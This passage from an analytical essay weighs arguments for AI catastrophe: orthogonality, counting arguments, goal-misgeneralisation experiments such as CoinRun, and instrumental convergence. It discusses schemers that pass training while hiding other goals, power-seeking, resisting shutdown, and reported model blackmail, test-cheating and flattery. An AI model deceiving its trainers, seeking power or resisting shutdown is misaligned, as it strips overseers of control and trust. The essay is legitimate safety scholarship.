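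If we stress the word "could", this means that intelligence rules out very few goals. But "extremely little constraint" also suggests that knowing an agent's intelligence hardly helps us guess its goals. That is a claim about probability, and it isn't weaker than the claim about existence. A loaded die could show any face and still land on six 99 times out of 100, so we can sometimes predict an outcome with confidence even when no outcome is ruled out.

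The ambiguity seems to have come in during revision. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, claimed that if we could construct human-level AIs at all, we could construct them with more or less any final goals. That is clearly a claim about what people could do. Armstrong may have softened it because he couldn't show that every goal could be built into an AI, but the softer wording is easier to misread.

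Armstrong also begins the published paper with evidence about people. He writes that scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that a few, such as Ted Kaczynski, did evil things. He takes this as a hint that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect people's ethics. A list of names can show that brilliance and cruelty sometimes go together, but to show that they're uncorrelated, we would have to know how common cruelty is among brilliant people and among everyone else.

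Armstrong doesn't conclude that AIs will probably have bad goals. He expects a particular team to build the first AIs by particular methods, and to aim at a narrow target among the possible goals. For designers, he thinks the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. He comes closest to a counting argument when he discusses people who expect all superintelligences to end up with similar goals, whatever their designers intended. He asks why, if designers can miss their target, accidents and faulty work wouldn't lead to a much wider range of goals instead of a narrower one. He doesn't take the question further, and to get a probability from it he would have to say how such errors are distributed over the possible goals, which again requires a measure.

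The equal-likelihood reading actually combines two claims. One is that goals are statistically independent of intelligence:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{intelligence})=P(\text{goal})$$

This means that learning how intelligent an AI is doesn't change the probability that it has a given goal. Independence doesn't tell us what that probability is. Intelligence and goals would still be independent if, at every level of intelligence, 99 AIs in 100 had the goals their makers intended. To conclude that a superintelligence will probably be hostile or indifferent to us, one also has to claim that probability is spread evenly over all the possible goals, most of which have nothing to do with human welfare, and independence doesn't support that claim.

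Both objections from 2024 apply to the even spread. The indifference objection applies because "evenly" has no definite meaning without a specified measure. The overfitting objection applies if someone expects training to pick evenly among the goals that fit the training data, since the same assumption failed badly for functions.

Some people seem to have argued this way. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) recalls that staff at Yudkowsky's institute liked to say that a "random mind" from the space of possible minds almost surely wouldn't care about humans. Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build general AI, grants this but points out that a mind that people engineer and teach isn't random, and neither are its descendants. He sums up the worry in three steps.

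1. Many possible minds are much more powerful than humans and indifferent to them.
2. The powerful AIs we create, and their descendants, will possibly (or very probably) be indifferent to humans.
3. Advanced AIs that are indifferent to humans will likely do bad things to them.

Goertzel finds the first step hard to argue with and is unsure about the third. He thinks the second can be defended if it is worded with "possibly", but that people had been saying "very probably" without a good argument. He also makes fun of Bostrom's phrase "in principle", pointing out that the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. The joke goes a little too far if we take it as an argument about AI. We can calculate from physics that the chicken is extremely unlikely, but we have no comparable calculation for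 an indifferent superintelligence. Goertzel himself calls that possibility scary and says only that our uncertainty doesn't justify giving it a high probability.

### Belrose's charge against Bostrom's book

More than eight years later, Belrose made much the same charge in the discussion with Lance Bush and in comments on the post announcing it. The charge has four parts.

1. There are definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make the orthogonality thesis true, but they make it trivial.
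2. Those definitions are unhelpful, and on better ones the thesis is false.
3. If something is possible, it doesn't follow that it is likely.
4. On the most straightforward reading, chapters 7 and 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* move from the possibility of a dangerous AI to its probability.

Nobody disputes the third part. The first is partly right, and Armstrong says something similar. He calls the thesis "trivially true" for an AI with an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes and that the AI tries to maximise), because a programmer can replace the formula with another. He adds that many possible AIs, including neural networks, don't work like this, and neither do people, which is why he needs his other arguments.

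The second part depends on what better definitions would look like. Some philosophers would call an agent intelligent only if its ends were reasonable. The reply in Arbital is that a definition can't make a paperclip maximiser any less powerful. If it can build structures around stars to capture their energy, it is dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent. To show that the thesis is false in a way that matters for safety, a critic would have to show that the ability to do such things brings certain goals with it. Belrose also doubts that AIs have goals in the sense Bostrom needs, but that is a separate argument about goal realism.

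The fourth part is the most serious because Belrose accuses Bostrom himself of the fallacy, not just careless readers. Belrose's main reason is that the thesis is so weak that Bostrom would have had little need to mention it without a step from possibility to probability. Belrose adds that Bostrom's book changed many people's careers, including Belrose's own.

The key passage is in chapter 8, titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom first says that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and scientific curiosity. He says it may be possible, with deliberate effort, to build one that values human welfare, but it is "no less possible", and "technically a lot easier", to build one that cares only about calculating pi. He says this "suggests" that the first superintelligence may end up with a "random or reductionistic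 final goal" unless people take particular care.

Whether Belrose is right depends on what Bostrom's word "this" refers to. If it refers to the claim that an AI devoted to pi is "no less possible", Belrose is right, because Bostrom has gone straight from what is possible to what we should expect. If it refers to the claim that such an AI is "technically a lot easier" to build, Bostrom has given a separate reason, which is that people who make no special effort tend to end up with whatever is easy to make. That reason may be wrong about AI, but it doesn't rely on counting possibilities.

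The word "reductionistic" favours the second interpretation. Complicated goals far outnumber simple ones, so an even draw from all the goals one could write down would almost never produce one as simple as calculating pi. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to have a simple goal, so he must think that the way people build AIs favours simple goals. "Random" does suggest that every goal is equally likely, though he may only mean a goal that nobody chose with much care. The equal-likelihood reading wouldn't help him anyway, because if simple goals are easier to build, then goals are not all equally likely.

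So the passage rests on a claim about engineering, and probably not on a count. Bostrom gives this claim very little support. In the 2012 paper, he makes it in one sentence, saying that it "would be easier" to create an AI with simple goals than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal by hand, since a few lines of code can specify the digits of pi and nobody knows how to do the same for human welfare. If the goal comes from training instead, the length of its description in code may matter much less than the contents of the training data.

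Bostrom's conclusion is also weaker than many readers remember. He writes only that the first superintelligence "may" have such a goal. A reconstruction of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) likewise concludes only that it "could" pose a profound threat to human existence. Premises about what could happen can support a conclusion about what could happen without any fallacy. Even with these hedges, Bostrom is still open to some criticism. Goertzel complains that much of the book suggests that AI built by ordinary science would probably kill everyone, although no sentence says so outright. He thinks chapter 8 supports only a "maybe" to the question in its title, "Is the default outcome doom?", and he notes that no matching chapter asks whether the default outcome is utopia.

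### The reply that orthogonality is supposed to be obvious

One commenter under Belrose's post accepted much of the criticism but still defended the orthogonality thesis. The commenter was willing to call it trivial, or rather extremely obvious, since some people do deny it. The commenter also agreed that people often quote the thesis as if it meant that AIs will probably have bad goals, which it doesn't, and that they switch between the weak claim and the strong one when challenged. But the commenter said that this doesn't make the thesis wrong.

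The commenter thought Bostrom was trying to make two separate points in the passage. The first was that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, and the second was that simple goals are easier to build. The commenter rejected the second point, and so was hardly defending Bostrom's conclusion. The commenter also thought Bostrom should have explicitly warned readers about the fallacy and was partly to blame for their misunderstanding.

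This also answers Belrose's question about why anyone would bring up so weak a claim. Some people do think that a superintelligence would see for itself what is right. In a note to his draft, Armstrong said he was arguing against the instinctive thought that if an AI "were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who believe this to give positive arguments for it. He could point to published work in which philosophers argue that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others or contradict itself, a claim that a single possible exception would refute.

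Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the same account in *Orthogonality*, on the website for their book on superintelligence risk, *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that the thesis has no bearing on "how easy or hard it is" to create an AI with a particular goal, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They are pessimistic because they think gradient descent most easily produces preferences that are "complex, weird, and unintended". Bostrom expected the easy goals to be simple. All three accept orthogonality but disagree about which goals will turn up by default, so orthogonality can't support either prediction.

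This reply works well for the existence reading, but it doesn't justify citing orthogonality to answer doubts about how likely disaster is. Someone who says that an AI trained on human writing will probably pick up some human values isn't claiming that all possible minds are kind, so the mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser doesn't answer them.

### Whether knowledge is neutral between goals

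On the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips could not only exist but be at least as good at making them as we would be if we were doing it for money. Arbital illustrates this by supposing that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat.

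Under the strong form, the only difficulty is in the goal itself. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, whatever the aliens offered, and an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better. The strong form could still be false. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if it had a mental defect that stopped it from seeing how pointless they are, which would make it less capable than someone who makes paperclips for pay. The strong form is therefore not trivial. Belrose doesn't call it trivial either, and in a comment under the post called it "pretty obviously false".

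Belrose's reason was that knowledge and skills are not neutral between values, and that some goals are much harder to instil because the relevant training data is harder to find. In Belrose's view, Yudkowsky ignores this because he still thinks of AI as something people design by hand rather than train with deep learning. Belrose cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued in an earlier debate with Yudkowsky that the key component of intelligence is "content".

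The commenter who had defended the thesis agreed that current methods make some goals harder to instil than others, and that an AI may pursue some goals less competently. But the commenter took the strong form to be about whether an AI pursues a goal at all, not how well it does so. This doesn't quite work as a defence of Yudkowsky's version, which is explicitly about competence. The paperclip maximiser is supposed to be as good at making paperclips as somebody paid to make them.

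Another reader mentioned AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go without records of human games, using only computing power, an algorithm and a simulation of the game. AlphaZero is a good example of skill without human data, but a weak one of neutrality between goals, because the simulator could generate endless practice for one goal, winning the game. No such simulator exists for most goals an AI might have.

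A better answer is that different goals draw on much of the same knowledge. An AI that wants paperclips needs to know about metals, factories and people, and so does an AI that wants to cure diseases. The Arbital article argues that a paperclip maximiser would not lack curiosity, because it could see as well as we can that scientific research would eventually lead to more paperclips. This argument uses instrumental convergence, and it suggests that scarce data matters less to what an AI can do than Belrose implies. But it doesn't answer the point about instilling goals, because an AI may know everything about paperclips without training having led it to want them.

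Yudkowsky's version makes no claim on that point. According to the Arbital article, there is at least one possible agent for each goal, and the thesis is "not meant to be true of" every way of constructing agents. The strong form is about what someone with a deep understanding of minds could design, and engineers who train networks don't have that understanding. So Belrose's objection doesn't refute the strong form as Yudkowsky defines it, but it does refute anyone who cites the strong form to show that training could give an AI one goal as easily as another. The two objections to counting arguments don't affect the strong form, because it compares how hard agents are to design and doesn't depend on how many there are.

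Even if the strong form is false, that might not be good news. In comments on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality was far too high. He suggested that only some goals might remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, for example because trainers can only supervise goals that are direct functions of what the AI senses. He thought that if orthogonality failed, human values were much more likely than paperclip-making to be a goal that such an AI could not keep.

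## From possible goals to the goals that training produces

The case for catastrophe depends on the default-goal premise that, without special effort, training will give an AI goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom supported it mainly by remarking that simple goals are easier to build. More recent defenders argue from how training works, and their best-known argument begins with the number of goals that training does not rule out.

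### Many ways to do well in training

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI may pursue something other than what people trained it to pursue, because "there are many ways to perform well in training". An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely end up with a mixture of them, and that its behaviour after it became much smarter would depend on that mixture.

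In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Many different sets of motives would lead an AI to do well in training.
2. What the AI does outside training depends on which set it has.
3. Few of these sets would lead a much more capable AI to do what people want.
4. So a much more capable AI will probably not do what people want.

The first two steps contain no probabilities and are hard to dispute. They support Yudkowsky and Soares's warning in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI which acts nice 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice. The fourth step is a counting inference, like the last step of Carlsmith's strict argument. It has to support a very strong conclusion, because the book describes a mature AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. If all we know is that many motives would fit, we should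 be unsure which one the AI has, not nearly certain that it has a bad one.

The barn painter likes smooth strokes and gets them by painting the barn, so it has no need to pretend and isn't a schemer. Its motives have to fit the training task fairly closely, whereas a schemer could want almost anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an analogy that involves no counting. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, but when people invented sperm and egg banks, few rushed to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to each be born with one of their chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 49 per cent said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents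 were not typical and the offer came from "a shady superbeing". Still, most people plainly don't want as many descendants as possible, so selection for one thing can produce creatures that want something else.

Whether gradient descent does the same depends on how closely it resembles evolution. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who co-founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, argue that the resemblance is slight. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think human learning is a closer parallel. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too. Both analogies are loose,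 and experiments in which researchers trained networks and then checked what the networks pursued provide more direct evidence.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore led to the same reward, and more training on such levels could not have distinguished between them.

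The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained players still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. The reward was correct, but in the training levels a player could earn it by pursuing either the coin or the end of the level.

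A player that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so its score can be misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

These results support the first two steps of the argument but fit the fourth less well. A vast number of goals would have earned full reward in training, including "get the coin if it is at the far right, and otherwise jump on the spot". If training had been equally likely to produce each of them, different runs would have produced different and mostly bizarre behaviour. But the players behaved consistently when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting values. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome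 depends mostly on inductive bias, and that going right was probably easier to learn than going to the coin.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that a second attempt at training would give a different result. A critic on LessWrong replied that deep learning is much more regular than people might have guessed in 2006. The critic cited Draxler and colleagues, who found that one can move gradually between the results of two training runs without the loss rising much. The critic also cited Moschella and colleagues, who found that networks trained on different data represent things so similarly that one network can use another's representations without extra training. Neither study was about goals, but both make it less plausible that the result of training is a matter of chance.

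CoinRun also shows that a small change in training can change what the players pursue. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the players went for the coin far more often, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a similar test in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. Players trained this way also went for the coin when it was elsewhere. No coin had appeared in the other four fifths during training, so many rules would have fitted the training levels and failed there.

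Other experiments were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. Somewhat to their surprise, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

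In another game, an agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

One test found two unintended goals within a single CoinRun player, which was trained with one component to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The component that estimated reward gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been. But in all 114 cases where the player reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

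So training can produce unintended goals, even with a correct reward, when the training examples fit more than one goal. But all the unintended goals in these experiments were closely related to the intended one: a direction, a place, a colour or a means to the reward. None looked like a random draw from all the goals that would have fitted. The remedy also required the researchers to know which ambiguity to remove. Giving an AI realistic training in situations where it is powerful enough to ignore us is much harder than moving a coin.

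### Whether the argument would rule out deep learning

CoinRun entered the dispute over counting when LessWrong users reviewed *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which became eligible for the forum's yearly review at the end of 2025. One reviewer disliked much of the essay but thought its main point was underappreciated enough to deserve "a very grudging +9". The reviewer saw the phrase "many ways to perform well in training" as a clear example of the reasoning Belrose and Pope attacked.

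The reviewer pointed out that astronomically many crazy rules would have matched the few levels with relocated coins, but the players learned to look for the coin. (The reviewer said that the relocated coins had "fixed the problem", which is a little too strong, since Langosco and colleagues report only a great improvement.) The reviewer also asked why the argument wouldn't rule out everything people already do with deep learning. Image classifiers work on new pictures, and chatbots follow new instructions, even in other languages when their instruction training was in English. Neither should happen if having many ways to do well in training meant that a model probably wouldn't learn the one we wanted.

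A defender replied that nobody serious gives every goal equal probability. One should weight goals by their complexity, or by the best available account of what training favours, and add up the weights. The unwanted outcomes still vastly outweighed the wanted ones on every reasonable measure the defender could think of. The defender added that weighted arguments predict that networks generalise, so the success of image classifiers doesn't count against these arguments.

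The reviewer then asked what the counting still contributed to the argument. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true figure is close to 0.6, because a few of the guesses are far more probable than all the rest. The defender answered that one can always multiply the number of possibilities by their probabilities. That is correct, but the result then depends mostly on the probabilities. Someone who says that bad goals outweigh good ones on every reasonable measure has to show this for at least one measure that resembles training, and the defender didn't do so in the exchange.

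The two were also asking different questions. The reviewer asked whether an AI learns the task its trainers intended, while the defender asked whether it ends up with something like human values, or at least a willingness to defer to people. The defender also admitted to not really knowing what "get what you train for" means. A network could do the intended task correctly on every new example anyone tries and still have no concern for people, so the success of image classifiers is good evidence about the reviewer's question and much weaker evidence about the defender's. But Yudkowsky and Soares present "many ways to perform well" as a reason an AI wouldn't pursue what its makers trained it to pursue, and the reviewer's objection to that argument is strong.

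### Counting and simplicity as one argument

The reviewer later cut the vote from +9 to +1 because of a comment by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The reviewer had thought that if training favours simple goals, nobody should treat the AI's goal as a random pick from a long list. Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin".

He imagined a program that contains the words "The goal is", followed by the name of a goal. The list of possible endings that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than the list that contains only "helpfulness". That is the counting argument. But "The goal is" is also a shorter piece of text than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter text and takes its goal from whatever happens to be in the next part of memory, it is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. That is the simplicity argument.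 If it takes *k* bits to specify helpfulness, the two give the same number:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{2^{k}}}_{\text{one ending among }2^{k}}=\underbrace{2^{-k}}_{\text{the cost of }k\text{ extra bits}}$$

Byrnes added that even the simplest goal, perhaps something like "blackness", would obviously be terrible for a powerful AI to have. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't make the outcome safe. Like Hubinger, he thought Belrose and Pope were wrong to say that such reasoning predicts overfitting.

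The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the bits that name the goal are free to vary. In CoinRun they aren't, because a player that wanted blackness would do badly and training would change it. Byrnes answered that a sufficiently capable AI with any goal would do well in training, by scheming. He accepted that this is far beyond CoinRun players and was unsure how well it described even the best language models of the time. He would agree that counting arguments give "negligible evidence for AI doom" if there were some other reason to rule out this kind of scheming.

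This is a large concession. Byrnes's counting argument is coherent, but it applies to schemers, not to the barn painter, whose motives have to fit the task. Training heavily restricts the possible goals of an AI that isn't scheming, and inductive bias seems to decide among those that remain. A schemer's possible goals are unlimited, but anyone making the argument must first explain how the schemer came about. The argument also assumes that the AI stores its goal separately from the rest of its workings, which Belrose and Pope deny.

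The reviewer and Byrnes also found that they had been assuming different kinds of simplicity. Byrnes meant the length of a program, regardless of its speed. The reviewer had assumed that networks also favour programs that run quickly, and a deceiver has extra work because it must keep track of both the truth and its false story. Byrnes accepted this as evidence against scheming, though possibly a tiny amount. He added that anyone worried about a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities among networks no longer matters. That seems right about the abilities, but an AI that can deceive still has to spend effort whenever it does so, and training might favour one that doesn't deceive.

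### Whether friendly goals are rare on almost any measure

The author of the May 2026 LessWrong post dismissed a commenter's claim that friendly goals are rare on almost any measure as a counting argument about counting arguments. That reply is fair if "almost any measure" means that most measures have this property. There is no more an agreed way to count measures than there is to count goals, and nobody thinks that a training run picks its measure at random. But the commenter added that one could make friendly goals common only by building a lot of specific information about friendliness into the measure. This is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on counting measures. A standard result about codes makes it precise for a single goal *g*. Let K(*g*) be the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal, and K(P) the length of the shortest description of a probability distribution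 P over goals. Then, apart from a small constant,

$$K(g)\le K(P)+\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)}$$

This holds because one can describe *g* by describing the distribution and then giving *g*'s label in a code that assigns shorter labels to likelier goals. If describing the goal takes a million bits and describing the distribution takes only a thousand, the goal's probability can't be much above 1 in 2^999,000. So no simple distribution can make a particular complicated goal likely.

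The inequality still doesn't establish the default-goal premise. It applies to one specific goal, and if people could live well with a wide range of AI goals, even a simple distribution might give that range a large share of the probability. More importantly, the distribution that comes out of training isn't simple. A full description of it would have to include the training data, which for a language model is an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they think is right. The commenter had made an exception for measures that contain very specific information, and training data may well provide it. But a model could use that information to understand people without coming to care about them, and we can't tell from the inequality which will happen.

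The same commenter gave some illustrative numbers, which they said were just the first that came to mind. The chance that a random network with superhuman intelligence is friendly might be 1 in 10^9,999. If the network began as a model trained to predict human text, the chance might be about 20 per cent, after averaging over great uncertainty. With further training to make it behave well, it might be 50 per cent. On these numbers, the original count contributes little, because if training can turn odds with ten thousand digits into even odds, it would hardly matter if the original odds had only five thousand digits. The commenter agreed that "almost all the work" lies in finding out what training does.

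The two disagreed more sharply about what to believe in the meantime. The author didn't want to assign even odds, or perhaps any definite odds, to the outcome of a process that nobody understands. The commenter proposed an imaginary bet in which the author would win a billion dollars if superintelligence didn't kill everyone and lose one cent if it did. Anybody who takes the bet has at least a rough probability in mind. The author accepted this but was still reluctant to bet at close to even odds. So a critic who rejects the counting argument still has to make some estimate if decisions depend on it.

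### Selection and the parallel with creationism

SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to an argument that creationists use against evolution. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could never have found one by chance. The calculation leaves out selection, which keeps small improvements, and the tendency of things that work to resemble other things that work. It would be very hard to arrive at the protein for seeing green from scratch, but it is much easier to get there from the protein for seeing red, which is about 96 per cent similar.

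Gyges thinks AI development works in the same way. Engineers start from existing systems and from data that people produced, rather than drawing minds from the space of all possible minds. It would be difficult to build a capable AI without giving it a great deal of information about human values, since that would require leaving out all language, among other things. In Gyges's view, things are likely to go suddenly wrong only if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing systems.

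The parallel with proteins counts against treating an AI's goals as a random draw, but it helps less in working out what training selects. Evolution finds proteins that work because organisms with faulty proteins leave fewer offspring. Training favours good behaviour during training, but the worry is about how the AI will behave later, when it is more powerful and in new circumstances. Selection can explain a rare result if the process selected for it, so we need a further reason to expect good behaviour in situations where nothing selected for it. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to such situations. CoinRun players trained with coins in the last fifth of the level later found coins throughout it, but the mouse kept going to its corner.

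Gyges also accuses Yudkowsky of having relied on a counting argument all along. Gyges's evidence includes a 2013 article in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we find worthwhile, and the phrase "vanishingly unlikely" in the book. Gyges argues that such words make sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two spaces, since there is surely some chance that a research programme succeeds.

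This is a plausible reading of the 2013 sentence, though strictly that sentence describes what would happen if the goals were random and doesn't claim that they will be. It is a less convincing account of everything Yudkowsky and Soares say. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they expect AIs to steer towards strange things because training refines their motives out of shallow heuristics. "Go right" is a good example of such a heuristic. This claim about how training works could be true even if there were few possible goals. It makes unintended goals reasonable to expect without making good goals vanishingly unlikely, because the "go right" experiments also show that better training levels can greatly improve the result.

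### Evidence from language models

Barnett and colleagues use a parody to attack the move from the third step of the argument to the fourth. They quote a passage from the book's website in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that most possible goals related to friendly role-playing wouldn't produce good results if an AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could explain this, and one could say that most of them aren't generous. The coworker might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

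The parody shows again that a list of possible motives is little help in judging which one is likely. But we trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs more capable than we are. Barnett and colleagues have some relevant evidence, since millions of people use AIs every day in situations that weren't in the training data, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill people. This counts against the idea that current training usually produces hostile motives that are visible in behaviour. It is weaker evidence against motives that would become visible only if the AI had much more power.

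Barnett and colleagues also object that the six kinds of bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of "alien drives" are all recognisably human failings. These include blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattery of users and an episode in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this hardly matters, because a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster. The commenter is right about the default-goal premise, which requires only that goals be unintended. Cheating on programming tasks is unintended whether or not people do it too. But the resemblance to human failings does count against the claim that an AI's goals will be pointless and alien.

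Thorstad argues most directly that the problem will shrink. He agrees that goals can misgeneralise, but expects this to happen less, and within a narrower range, as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. A simple agent may collect useless keys, but a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it replied that this would be pointless because only chests earned points.

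This is good evidence that the model understood the game, but weaker evidence about its goals. The agent in the original experiment failed because of what it had learned to pursue, and a system that can describe the right goal may still pursue another. Thorstad's general point is more persuasive, since variety in training did help in most of the experiments. But variety helps only with ambiguities that the training data resolve, and the mouse needed a lot of it before it stopped relying on the corner.

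Thorstad also objects to the idea that a larger number of bad outcomes makes a bad goal more likely. Suppose he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime. But adding them wouldn't make him much more likely to be a criminal, because the number of options played no part in forming his character. The number of terrible options might likewise have little effect on an AI's values. The example leaves open whether training will give an AI good values, and we have to look at the training to find out.

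### How far wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad argues that the default-goal premise is too weak to support the case for catastrophe. His example is an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. The premise would be true of this AI, because nobody intended that goal. But the case for catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about the loss of human control, or that wants something else so much that it would accept that loss. He thinks no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to that degree of error.

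Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that small errors are safe. They imagine a superintelligence that has acquired every human value except a preference for novelty. It might make the same "best" day repeat forever. They don't consider this outcome plausible, and offer it only to show that a nearly perfect set of values could still lead to a very bad future. In the green tea case, the danger depends on what limits the AI's interest in tea. The error may be harmless if the AI also values human freedom, but it might grow into a large one if the AI doesn't and has the power to rearrange the world.

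*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two. It argues that strange motives are dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term results extremely hard, but so are human-like motives with other flaws. The essay's main argument for worrying less than Yudkowsky and Soares do is that people don't need to build such AIs, especially at the intermediate levels of ability at which AIs could help with safety research. On this view, an unintended goal is far less dangerous in an AI that doesn't try to reshape the future to achieve it.

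## Instrumental convergence as a claim about means

The danger of an unintended goal depends partly on what an AI would do to achieve it. The instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict this without knowing the goal. But people use the term for at least three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents with many different goals would pursue power, and that they would pursue it even if this meant disempowering humanity. The first claim is close to common sense, but the argument that AI would cause a catastrophe depends on the third.

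### Having power and pursuing it

Bostrom's own sentence contains two of these claims, joined by the word "implying", and Gallow separates them. Under what Gallow calls the convergent instrumental value thesis, a superintelligent agent would probably find power, technology, resources and so on useful. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow denies that the second follows from the first. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

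When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, it is often unclear which of two claims they mean. One is that power would be useful to the AI if it had it, which is easy to defend. The other is that pursuing power would be rational for the AI, which is the claim that matters for predicting its behaviour.

Some people have told Gallow that getting power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This is only partly convincing. Bostrom imagines space probes that copy themselves, so that an AI could colonise much of the observable universe after one successful launch. Almost any AI with a use for resources would think that launch worthwhile. But better technology doesn't reduce every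 kind of drawback. An AI that minds taking what belongs to other people may mind it just as much after becoming cleverer.

Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds a third claim.

- Goal Realization: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many different intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
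- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is a claim about goals, while Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents, which usually have more than one goal. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a still stronger claim. Most people, including Thorstad, hope to be paid every month, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. Most people wouldn't want that control even if they thought they could get it.

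The bank robbery is a better example than the billionaire for thinking about superintelligence. Gallow doesn't seek a fortune because it would take too long and might not work, but a more capable agent could overcome both obstacles. Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank even supposing that the robbery would succeed.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies this to survival. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know that survival serves its goals taken together, and how it weighs them when they conflict. To predict a catastrophe, we also need to know that it would resist in the situations where staying on would cause one. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent that had them might accept shutdown in those situations.

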